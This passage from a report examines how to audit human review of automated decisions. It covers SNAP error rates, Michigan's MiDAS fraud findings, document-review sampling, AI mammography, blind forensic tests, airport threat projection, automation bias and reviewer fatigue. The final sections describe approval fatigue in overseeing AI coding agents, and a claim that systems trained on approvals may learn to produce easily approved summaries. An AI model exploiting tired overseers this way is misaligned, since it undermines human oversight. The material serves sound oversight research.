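States review a total of 50,000 cases a year from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food-assistance scheme, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews about half of those again, according to its *SNAP Quality Control*. Reviewers check whether the household was eligible and received the right amount. If not, the state must recover the overpayment or make up the shortfall.

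In June, USDA (2026) published the latest national error rate, 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year. Overpayments and underpayments together totaled $10.1 billion. The rate covers the whole system, mostly caseworkers using conventional eligibility software, so it provides little evidence about AI.

The weakness in this design is that each state carries out the first review and has a financial stake in the result. For years, states with good error rates could earn federal bonuses. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015) concluded that the process understated the true rate, even though the second tier was already re-checking thousands of cases.

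USDA responded by questioning the states' results. In its *SNAP QC Update*, it said it expected to assign its own error rates to several states that had engaged in biased practices, which would make them ineligible for a bonus. It also withheld the 2014 bonuses while it investigated. In 2023 it proposed further rule changes in *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System*.

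A law passed in July 2025 greatly increases what states pay for high error rates. In most cases from October 2027, a state with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of its SNAP benefits itself. For a state that distributes $2 billion a year, each step adds $100 million. Brookings' *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* objects that the measured rate's margin of error is large compared with the steps. If that state's rate were measured at 6.5%, give or take 1.5 points, it could owe $100 million because of which cases happened to be in the sample.

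The payment error rate also excludes refusals of eligible families, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* points out. States draw a separate sample for refusals and other "negative" cases. A state under pressure could lower its payment error rate by turning away applicants with complicated incomes, whose payments are the easiest to get wrong.

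*Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) reports that SNAP cases fell by 10% between June 2025 and April 2026, even though unemployment rose slightly, and that recent commentary blames the new law. The timing fits that explanation, but a falling caseload doesn't show how many of the missing households were eligible. The sample of negative cases would be better evidence. When an AI recommends refusals, any penalty should apply to wrong refusals as well as wrong payments, and someone other than the office that pays the penalty should do the verifying.

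### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. MiDAS compared records by fixed rules and did not use machine learning. In many cases it also determined the outcome, and the state imposed a penalty without any staff member judging the case.

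The state later reviewed every fraud finding from this period that nobody had appealed. The final results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency had reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

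In all, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings. People had appealed fewer than 5,000 others, so appeals covered only about 7% of the cases.

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to deceive anyone, which the law treats very differently from fraud. MiDAS would have scored far better in an audit that counted a decision as an error only if the claimant was owed the money. The verification was also weak by the standards of BAM, since the agency was reviewing its own cases and had by then faced a federal lawsuit and pressure from Congress. Even so, only a very large bias in the review could explain a reversal rate of 85%.

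Many of the remaining errors arose because employers report wages by the quarter and the agency had spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 in every week, including those for which they truthfully reported no work. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of one batch of 6,872 reversals to this practice.

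Staff had been involved in every case in that batch. Some of them presumably found the accusation convincing because the averaged wages did not match what the claimant had reported. The averaged figure could mislead a reviewer in the same way an AI summary can, whereas a payslip or a call to the employer would have shown when the person had worked.

Computer-only findings continued for 22 months, and the agency's large-scale review produced no results until 2016. A random check could have exposed the problem within weeks. With 85% of findings wrong, a sample of 20 would have contained about 17 errors, and the chance of it containing fewer than ten would have been well under one in a thousand. An auditor who kept finding the same averaging mistake would also have known what to fix.

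The first cases reviewed were not a random sample. In an early state count of 22,427 cases, the error rate was 93% (Associated Press, 2017). Once the review was complete, the rate for computer-only findings was 85%.

The agency stopped issuing computer-only fraud findings in August 2015 and left the decision to trained staff. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a settlement that made the new practices binding. The agency also set out to refund more than $20.8 million, and the state reassigned the agency's director. BAM ran in Michigan throughout, but it samples payments and refusals and has no separate sample of fraud penalties. Even decades of auditing an office's main decisions may therefore not give it an error rate for a new kind of decision that its software starts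 to make.

### Sampling what the software threw away

In a US lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the dispute, which can mean searching millions of emails. Software discards most of them as irrelevant, and lawyers read the rest. In an elusion test, lawyers also read a random sample of the discarded documents, called the null set, to see what the software missed. The court in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* explained that elusion is the fraction of documents in the null set that are relevant.

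The elusion test works the same way for a machine-learning tool and a simple keyword search. eDiscovery Today's *Elusion Testing* (2023) describes a patent dispute between two companies, Deal Genius and O2COOL, in which a keyword search caused trouble. In January 2023, the court ordered Deal Genius to redo part of its search and test a sample of the null set. Deal Genius handed over 54 documents that March, but the two sides soon argued about the elusion test, and the court later set a 14 July deadline for handing over documents.

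The test is easy to misread because elusion can be low even when recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found, is also low. Suppose the null set had held 20,000 documents, and lawyers had found 5 relevant ones in a random sample of 1,000 (these figures are invented). Elusion would be 0.5%, but the search would have missed about 100 relevant documents. It would have found only 54 of about 154, for a recall of 35%. With just five relevant documents in the sample, that estimate is rough, and recall could be anywhere from about 19% to 62%.

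A smaller sample would be almost useless. Lawyers often sample about 385 documents, which gives a margin of error of five percentage points. If they found nothing relevant, as many as 0.8% of the null set could still be relevant, or about 155 documents, nearly three times the number Deal Genius produced. An overseer has the same problem with an AI that rejects most applications, because even a tiny error rate among the rejections can mean that it rejected most of the qualified applicants.

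ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overstate recall. It recommends sampling from three piles: documents the software discarded, documents lawyers read and marked relevant, and documents they read and marked irrelevant. Sampling the third pile can reveal relevant emails that the software selected for review but a lawyer marked irrelevant. The ordinary elusion test doesn't count these errors unless the null set includes the documents that lawyers rejected, as it did under the Deal Genius order.

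The verified outcome in all these tests is another lawyer's opinion, since no later event will show whether an email was relevant. That lawyer should not know which pile the email came from.

### Cancers found between screening rounds

Interval cancers provide much firmer evidence about breast screening decisions, though it takes years to arrive. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one. The reader or the AI should have seen some of them at screening. Checking for them requires little beyond linking records, because doctors make these diagnoses anyway.

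Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, used interval cancers to judge the Swedish MASAI trial. The trial randomly assigned women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped them detect cancer. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes, HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the interval cancer rates, and epocrates gives the accuracy figures.

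| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

These rates amount to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, a press release on ecancer, calls this a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it did. This result is important because the workflow also reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%.

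The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but extra detections raise sensitivity even if some of them are overdiagnoses, which was also a concern in the PRAIM study.

Of the five, MASAI is the strongest evidence about modern AI because it assigned women to groups at random and measured outcomes that neither the AI nor the radiologists determined. But its rates cover everyone in each group, not just the women whose scans the AI rated low-risk. To audit those scans, a screening programme would count the interval cancers that followed them separately. A panel would then re-read the original scans, mixed with scans of healthy women, to see which cancers had been visible, since some interval cancers grow quickly and could not have been seen at the time. At least one radiologist read each low-risk scan, so any visible cancer would have been missed by both the AI and a radiologist.

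The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the final results appeared in January 2026. If the AI had been missing more cancers, a programme that relied only on counting interval cancers would have kept using it for about three years. Counting interval cancers is a good test of whether to adopt an AI, but too slow a way to detect a faulty software update.

### Newer AI systems

Some recent checks of machine-learning and language-model systems use parts of this design. Pinterest's daily audit uses random samples, but its result depends on the whole moderation system, including content that nobody reported or removed, so it isn't an error rate for the AI's decisions. The specialists who checked the UK Home Office's asylum summaries compared each one with a transcript and did not establish whether the claimant needed protection.

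In US health insurance, the published figures mostly concern appeals. According to KFF figures reported by Healthcare Dive, two-thirds of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, half in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplace plans that people buy for themselves. Insurers have to publish only percentages, not the number of requests, so outsiders can't tell how many patients each figure covers. The health department inspector general's random check of 250 refusals is a better model. Even at BAM's price of about $490 a case, repeating it for 250 refusals recommended by an AI would cost an insurer only around $120,000.

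### Whose error was it?

An overseer can learn much more from these audits about the final decision than about the reviewer. Calculating an error detection rate requires knowing what the software recommended, what the person decided and what was true in the same case, and none of the five audits published all three.

Michigan came closest, but its figures aren't enough to tell what effect investigators had on errors. The reversal rate was 85% without an investigator and 44% with one, but the computer chose which cases to refer, and those may have been different from the start. The figures also include only cases that ended in a penalty, so they leave out accusations that an investigator looked at and dropped.

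Those missing cases could change the conclusion, because the published 44% is compatible with investigators having caught most of the computer's errors or very few of them. Investigators let through about 9,900 findings that the agency later reversed. If they also dropped 20,000 false accusations, they caught two-thirds of the errors, but if they dropped only 1,000, they caught 9%.

The other audits have different gaps. MASAI compares two complete workflows, so it can't show whether the radiologists fixed the AI's mistakes or its output helped them fix their own. BAM's form for a paid claim records who was responsible for an error and what the agency had already done about it, but has no field for whether a person or a program made the decision. As states automate more of this work, a rise in the error rate could come from the software, from staff who trust it too much, or from something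 else.

The remedy would add little to the roughly ten hours a state already spends investigating each sampled payment. If the state's software stored the original recommendation and the officer's first judgement, the investigator could copy both into the form in a minute or two. BAM could then measure, across the 23,000 payments it investigates each year, how often officers catch the software's mistakes and how often they overrule it when it is right.

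## Testing reviewers with known cases and outcome feedback

An office that stores every recommendation and every first judgement may still learn little about individual officers, because AI errors can be too rare to test each one. If the AI is wrong on 2% of claims, an audit of 500 claims will find about ten errors, or one for every two officers in an office of 20. Planted test cases supply more errors. The office puts a claim with a known answer into an officer's normal queue, attaches a wrong recommendation and checks whether the officer corrects it.

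To make a planted case, staff could take a closed claim whose verified outcome is "eligible", change the names and dates, and display a recommendation to refuse it. Ground-truth audits are a good source of wrong recommendations because they find errors the AI really made. Some planted cases should carry a correct recommendation. Otherwise, an officer who overturned everything would score 100%, and the office couldn't measure how often officers overturn correct recommendations. After the officer decides, the software has to intercept the planted case before it triggers a payment or letter or is counted in the office's statistics.

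### A laboratory that tests its own analysts

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, has tested its analysts this way since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. Staff in a separate quality division prepare the test cases. For a drunk-driving test, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the supplier's label and fill in the form for an invented driver. For a drugs test, they can use real drugs that the police were about to destroy. Each case gets a genuine police case number. The division can submit the request for analysis under the name of a real officer who has agreed to this, and it tells the officer about the test in case an analyst phones with a question.

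Keeping the tests out of real investigations also takes planning. Staff volunteers have their fingerprints in the local police database under false names. The fingerprint tests are limited to burglaries and other non-violent crimes, because the laboratory searches prints from those cases only in the local database.

By the end of 2018 the division had submitted 973 tests, and analysts had completed 901. In 40 of these, firearms examiners knowingly checked a colleague's work without seeing the colleague's conclusion. The other 861 were meant to be secret.

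| Section | Secret tests completed | Recognised by analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol and drugs (toxicology) | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Fingerprints | 141 | 4 (3%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| DNA, digital devices, audio and video | 30 | 0 |

Analysts spotted tests because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer, the fingerprints were too good, or a gun came from the laboratory's own collection. Quality division staff started writing with their non-dominant hand. The division also gives a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who correctly identifies a test, and charges $1 for a wrong guess, so that analysts report their suspicions. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward made analysts unusually alert to the programme.

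*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 firearms cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The laboratory rated all 901 results satisfactory, but its definition is generous because it accepts "inconclusive" when the marks are too poor to support a firmer conclusion. Examiners never declared a false match or a false exclusion, but they answered "inconclusive" for 119 of 386 pairs from the same gun (31%) and 106 of 143 pairs from different guns (74%). The laboratory had made some items difficult on purpose. Still, a suspect whose gun had not fired the bullet would have been cleared in only about a quarter of the different-gun comparisons. A benefits office that plants test cases would likewise have to decide whether to rate an officer's referral to a supervisor as satisfactory, and it should report those referrals separately.

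The answer key can also be wrong. One analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, and was right, because the quality division had contaminated the sample. Other tests exposed weak procedures. In one drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, so the laboratory added a third check.

Announced tests would be much easier to run, but people may perform better when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on declared ones.

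### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before saying one was present, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed more of the misses to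 lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

An officer who checks an AI that is wrong on 1% of claims is also looking for something rare. If Wolfe and colleagues' figures applied here, the officer would miss 3 of the 10 errors in 1,000 claims, while someone used to frequent errors would miss fewer than one. The better AI would still leave fewer wrong decisions in total. But an office that tested its officers while the AI made frequent errors would overestimate the share of errors they would catch once it improved. Reading a claimant's file differs greatly from scanning a picture, so the size of the effect in such work is a guess.

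Planted cases might counter the low-prevalence effect by making errors more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) with students who searched for a T among Ls. Adding displays that always contained a T and showing the students where it was after they answered made them better at finding the T in ordinary displays.

The benefit was limited to the type of target planted. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted display contained a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggests this happened because students looked first at items that resembled the target they had met most often in the planted displays. They did not inspect more of each display. An office that plants only forged payslips may therefore train its officers to look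 for forged payslips while they still miss false tenancy agreements.

The share of planted displays was also large. In the third experiment a quarter of all displays were planted, which doubled the share containing a target from 20% to 40%, and detection in the ordinary displays rose from 68% to 76%. Houston aims for tests to make up about 5% of its casework, and it is unknown whether so few would make anyone more alert.

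Greater alertness can also do harm if it leads officers to overturn more correct recommendations, as may happen with cognitive forcing. False alarms stayed rare in Becker and colleagues' experiments. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce missed targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

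### Fictional weapons at the airport

Airports have used planted cases on a far larger scale. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener should stop the bag, and the machine then shows that the weapon was not real. Many countries require the system. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected images. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they return to work if they score too low.

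It is much less clear whether the system helps screeners find real weapons. Becker and colleagues treat this as a possibility, because authorities have used the system mainly to train and monitor staff. Airports usually have no record of the real weapons that screeners miss, so they can't simply compare detection rates from before and after they introduced the system.

A high score may also partly reflect unrealistic test images. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. About 24% had visible faults, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. The problems were far more common when the machine had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%). Screeners could learn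 to look for the faults instead of the weapons, which would raise their scores while making security worse.

The US experience shows that a testing programme can easily decay. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that almost 14% of airports sent in no projection results in the 2013 fiscal year. Officials blamed new X-ray machines on which the software did not work and older ones that could not upload data. GAO has since marked its recommendation on collecting complete data as implemented.

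The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, also sends people through checkpoints with hidden prohibited items about 6,500 times a year. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran the same tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after TSA headquarters discussed the results with the airports. Teams that test themselves will probably get inflated scores, as happened when states graded their own food-assistance decisions.

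### What a score can support

An officer who catches 42 of 60 planted errors has an error detection rate of 70%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 57% to 80%. A colleague who catches 36 of 60 is ten points behind, but the margin of error on that difference is about 17 points, so the office can't tell which of them is better.

An officer who decides 100 claims a week, five of them with planted errors, will need 12 weeks to review 60 planted errors. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 320 planted errors, or some 15 months. Planting more each week would be quicker, but it would make errors, already more common than in normal work, more common still, and the office would then be measuring how officers behave when errors are common.

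Short reporting periods are especially unfair. Suppose officers get 20 planted errors a month and must retrain if they catch fewer than 60%. An officer whose true detection rate is 70% will fail about one month in nine by chance. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data before judging a screener and using a large library of images that represents the items screeners need to find.

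Results for a whole team are far more precise. If 20 officers each get 60 planted errors, the office has 1,200 results and a margin of error of about 2.6 points, provided the officers' mistakes are independent. The cases should differ between officers, or the figure will depend on how hard those 60 are. A team score is enough to decide whether officers are an adequate safeguard, which is what the overseer mainly needs to know.

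It also gives staff less reason to resent the tests. Officers who could lose their jobs over a monthly score have reason to hunt for tests, warn each other, or overturn anything that looks odd. Houston's gift cards make the hunt for tests a source of information, and Neuman and colleagues report that the results give examiners more confidence when they testify in court. Telling officers that tests exist, without saying which cases they are, seems fairer and safer than letting them find out. We would use individual scores mainly to offer help, unless someone's results are very poor over many months.

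### Training with an aid that fails

Training can also include planted errors, so that people see the software fail before they depend on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tried this in a simulated control task with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports that operators who had experienced failures in training were less complacent afterwards, meaning they checked the aid more thoroughly.

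The lesson may not carry over to other kinds of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. All the students heard that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, when it twice raised no alarm.

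In the main session the aid again failed to raise an alarm. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen such failures. The warned group did nearly as well the next time it happened (22% against 18%), so they had learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. But when the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all students followed it, and the training made no difference. With only 23 students, the exact percentages mean little, but the contrast is large. Similarly, an officer who has learned that the software misses fraud may still trust it when it wrongly recommends refusal.

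Reichenbach and colleagues used the same kind of simulation with 88 students. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted this diagnosis, compared with only 2 of the 44 who had seen an earlier wrong diagnosis. Five of these 11 students had opened all the information they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but four of the five seemed to have taken in little of it. Software that records whether an officer opened the file would count these as careful reviews.

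A review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results are compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the experiments show a reduction. They tested the effect within hours, so they don't show whether it lasts through months of correct recommendations, as an office would need it to.

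### Why doctors didn't learn from their own patients

Reviewers might also learn from being told how each case turned out. But when errors are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was wrong. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger in studies that gave feedback after every image. Summaries after a block of images had no reliable effect, though all the evidence on them came from a single publication.

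Feedback can also mislead people whose own decisions determine what they see. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited people online who said they worked as doctors and showed each of them 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, and in the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

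| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled barely sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated, effective drug | 89% | 56% |
| Doctors' rating of the drug (correct answer 50 out of 100) | 70 | 51 |
| Patients treated, useless drug | 78% | 37% |
| Doctors' rating of the drug (correct answer 0 out of 100) | 68 | 47 |

The doctors' own treatment choices made the labels look accurate. With the effective drug, a typical doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 patients in the first group would then recover and 14 in the second, a gap that arose only because the doctor had treated more of the first group. To discover this, the doctor would have had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients, but a typical doctor left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

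In the second experiment, 118 other doctors used a drug that did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they got it. Most of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug and most of them recovered, so the drug appeared to work. Doctors who treated more patients also tended to rate the drug more highly, but the correlation doesn't show which caused which.

The doctors may have been reasonable to follow the AI's labels, since they knew nothing about the disease. Vinas and colleagues concede that following an official-looking classification can be sensible in that position. The label was also the only information the doctors had about each patient, so a first judgement made without it would have been a guess. Their ratings of the drug are harder to excuse, because the recoveries they had just watched contradicted them.

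An overseer with every doctor's records would have had a much easier task. Together, the 105 doctors in the first experiment left about 340 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, enough to show that these patients recovered no more often than untreated patients with the other label. Pooling the records works well here because the patients differed only in their labels. In a real hospital, doctors might withhold a drug from the sickest patients, and a simple comparison would then mislead the overseer too.

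In the benefits office, a ground-truth audit avoids much of this difficulty because it verifies a random sample of both refusals and approvals. The office could then tell its officers the two error rates, which were 10% and 2% in the earlier example. These figures are more specific than the warning that failed to help Bahner and colleagues' students, but none of these experiments tested whether such figures change what reviewers do. Even if they don't, they are enough to justify correcting the software or sending every recommended refusal to a second officer.

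## Time, cost and where to spend review effort

Sending every recommended refusal to a second officer takes time, and so does having officers judge each claim before they see the recommendation. To find out whether evidence-first review is worth that time, an office can compare it with AI-first review:

net benefit per case = (AI error rate × gain in detection × harm per error) − (share of correct outputs × added false overrides × harm per false override) − review cost

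The gain in detection is the rise in the error detection rate, and added false overrides are the rise in the share of correct recommendations that reviewers overturn. The office has to express the harm from missed errors and false overrides in money. This is awkward when the harm is a family going without food, but any limit on staff time already implicitly assigns that harm a monetary value.

Suppose evidence-first review takes two extra minutes per claim and an officer costs €60 an hour, so each review costs €2 more, or €2,000 more per 1,000 claims. If the AI is wrong on 5% of claims and reviewers catch 60% of its errors instead of 40%, the office catches 10 more errors per 1,000 claims, at a cost of €200 per extra error caught. If the AI is wrong on only 0.5% of claims, the office spends the same €2,000 to catch one more error.

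Officers who judge first may also overturn more correct recommendations. If false overrides rise by one percentage point, the office with the 5% error rate catches 10 more errors per 1,000 claims but also overturns 9.5 more of the 950 correct recommendations. It spends €2,000 and makes almost as many wrong decisions as before. The spending could still be worthwhile if the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. The table assumes that the AI's errors are wrong refusals, which do €1,000 of harm each, and that false overrides do €200 each.

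| AI error rate | Extra errors caught per 1,000 | Added false overrides per 1,000 | Review cost per extra catch | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 9.5 | €200 | €6,100 |
| 2% | 4 | 9.8 | €500 | €40 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 9.95 | €2,000 | −€2,990 |

As the AI improves, officers have fewer errors to catch, but they still have to open every file, and there are slightly more correct recommendations they could wrongly overturn. Evidence-first review of every case therefore becomes harder to justify, unless the AI's errors are very harmful. At an error rate of 0.5%, review in the example breaks even when each error does about €4,000 of harm, and a missed cancer would easily do that much.

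The 20-point gain in detection is probably too high an estimate for trained reviewers. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, veterinary radiologists gained only 4 points when the AI was wrong and lost 2 when it was right. If those small differences were real and also held in the benefits office, evidence-first review would do net harm at a 5% error rate, even if it cost nothing, unless an AI error was at least 9.5 times as harmful as a false override. At a 2% error rate, an AI error would have to be about 25 times as harmful.

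The two-minute figure is also a guess. Answering first took the veterinary radiologists no longer, and it took the physicians in Everett and colleagues' study about a minute longer. Officers who used to confirm recommendations from the summary screen might need 20 minutes to read a file, which would raise the cost of each additional error caught from €200 to €2,000 at the 5% error rate. But their detection rate would presumably rise by more than 20 percentage points, because they had been checking so little before.

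An audit's cost depends much less on the caseload than the cost of extra review time does. US states spend about $490 to reinvestigate an unemployment claim. At that rate, an audit of 753 claims costs about $370,000, whether the office decides 50,000 or 5 million claims a year. Two extra minutes on every claim would cost the smaller office €100,000 and the larger one €10 million. A large office therefore has good reason to audit first, especially since the audit also provides the error rate used in the formula.

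### Answering first under time pressure

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured both speed and accuracy in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In their main experiment, 316 online participants had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through written rules. The best medicine scored 1, a less suitable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI alone averaged 0.70. Some participants saw on-screen timers, including one that allowed 60 seconds per alien. Overreliance here means accepting an AI suggestion that was not the best medicine.

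| | Average score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, no AI | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| No timers, AI-first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No timers, evidence-first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Timers, no AI | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Timers, AI-first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Timers, evidence-first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, the order made no clear difference. With timers, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice accepted fewer poor suggestions but took a third longer, and their accuracy was not clearly better. At those speeds, a person would score about 22 points in 20 minutes with AI-first review and about 17 with evidence-first review. An office with a long backlog might reasonably choose AI-first review, since waiting for a decision also harms claimants. Swaroop and colleagues did not test advice that appears only on request, leaving it for later work.

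Time pressure may also create habits that outlast it. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched timers on and off every five minutes, and participants who had worked with the timers on stayed fast when they were off.

Each person's overreliance was fairly stable, and its level in the first ten minutes predicted its level in the last ten. Among people working under time pressure, those who overrelied most scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the AI's answer first and 70% when they answered first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with the AI's answer in view. This analysis was exploratory and used only part of the data, but it suggests that an office could use planted test cases to find officers who often accept wrong recommendations, and require evidence-first review only from them.

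### Approval fatigue

The gain in detection can also shrink over a working day. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, both Anthropic and the search company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

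In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that long runs of routine approvals tire people, and that months of such work erode the skills they need to recognise a bad action. If developers then train the system on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking. The paper recommends evidence-first review, breaks, rotation between tasks, planted errors and regular work without AI. It is a position paper that draws on other people's evidence and does not test these remedies.

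Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of reviewer fatigue. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

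The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the automatic check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers were also not protecting their own code, so real users may be more careful, though they still approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

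Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, and 3% of individual requests. They may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person about everything can be less safe than asking about less. Anthropic's figures illustrate this. If people catch 17% of the dangerous commands they review when fresh and 5% when tired, a filter that asks rarely enough to keep them fresh catches more than asking about everything, as long as it shows them at least 30% of the dangerous commands.

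Fatigue may also affect people who make much weightier decisions. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a conference abstract, analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. With an AI that marked possible growths, doctors found an adenoma in 49.9% of patients in their first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without the AI, the figures were 39.4% and 40.9%, so the AI's advantage had disappeared by the later procedures. General tiredness would also have lowered the detection rate without the AI, so the repeated alerts are a plausible cause of the drop.

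### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Evidence-first review depends on how accurate people are without AI, so it would lose value if using AI made them less accurate on their own. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced a similar AI. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they performed with the AI switched off in the three months after. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

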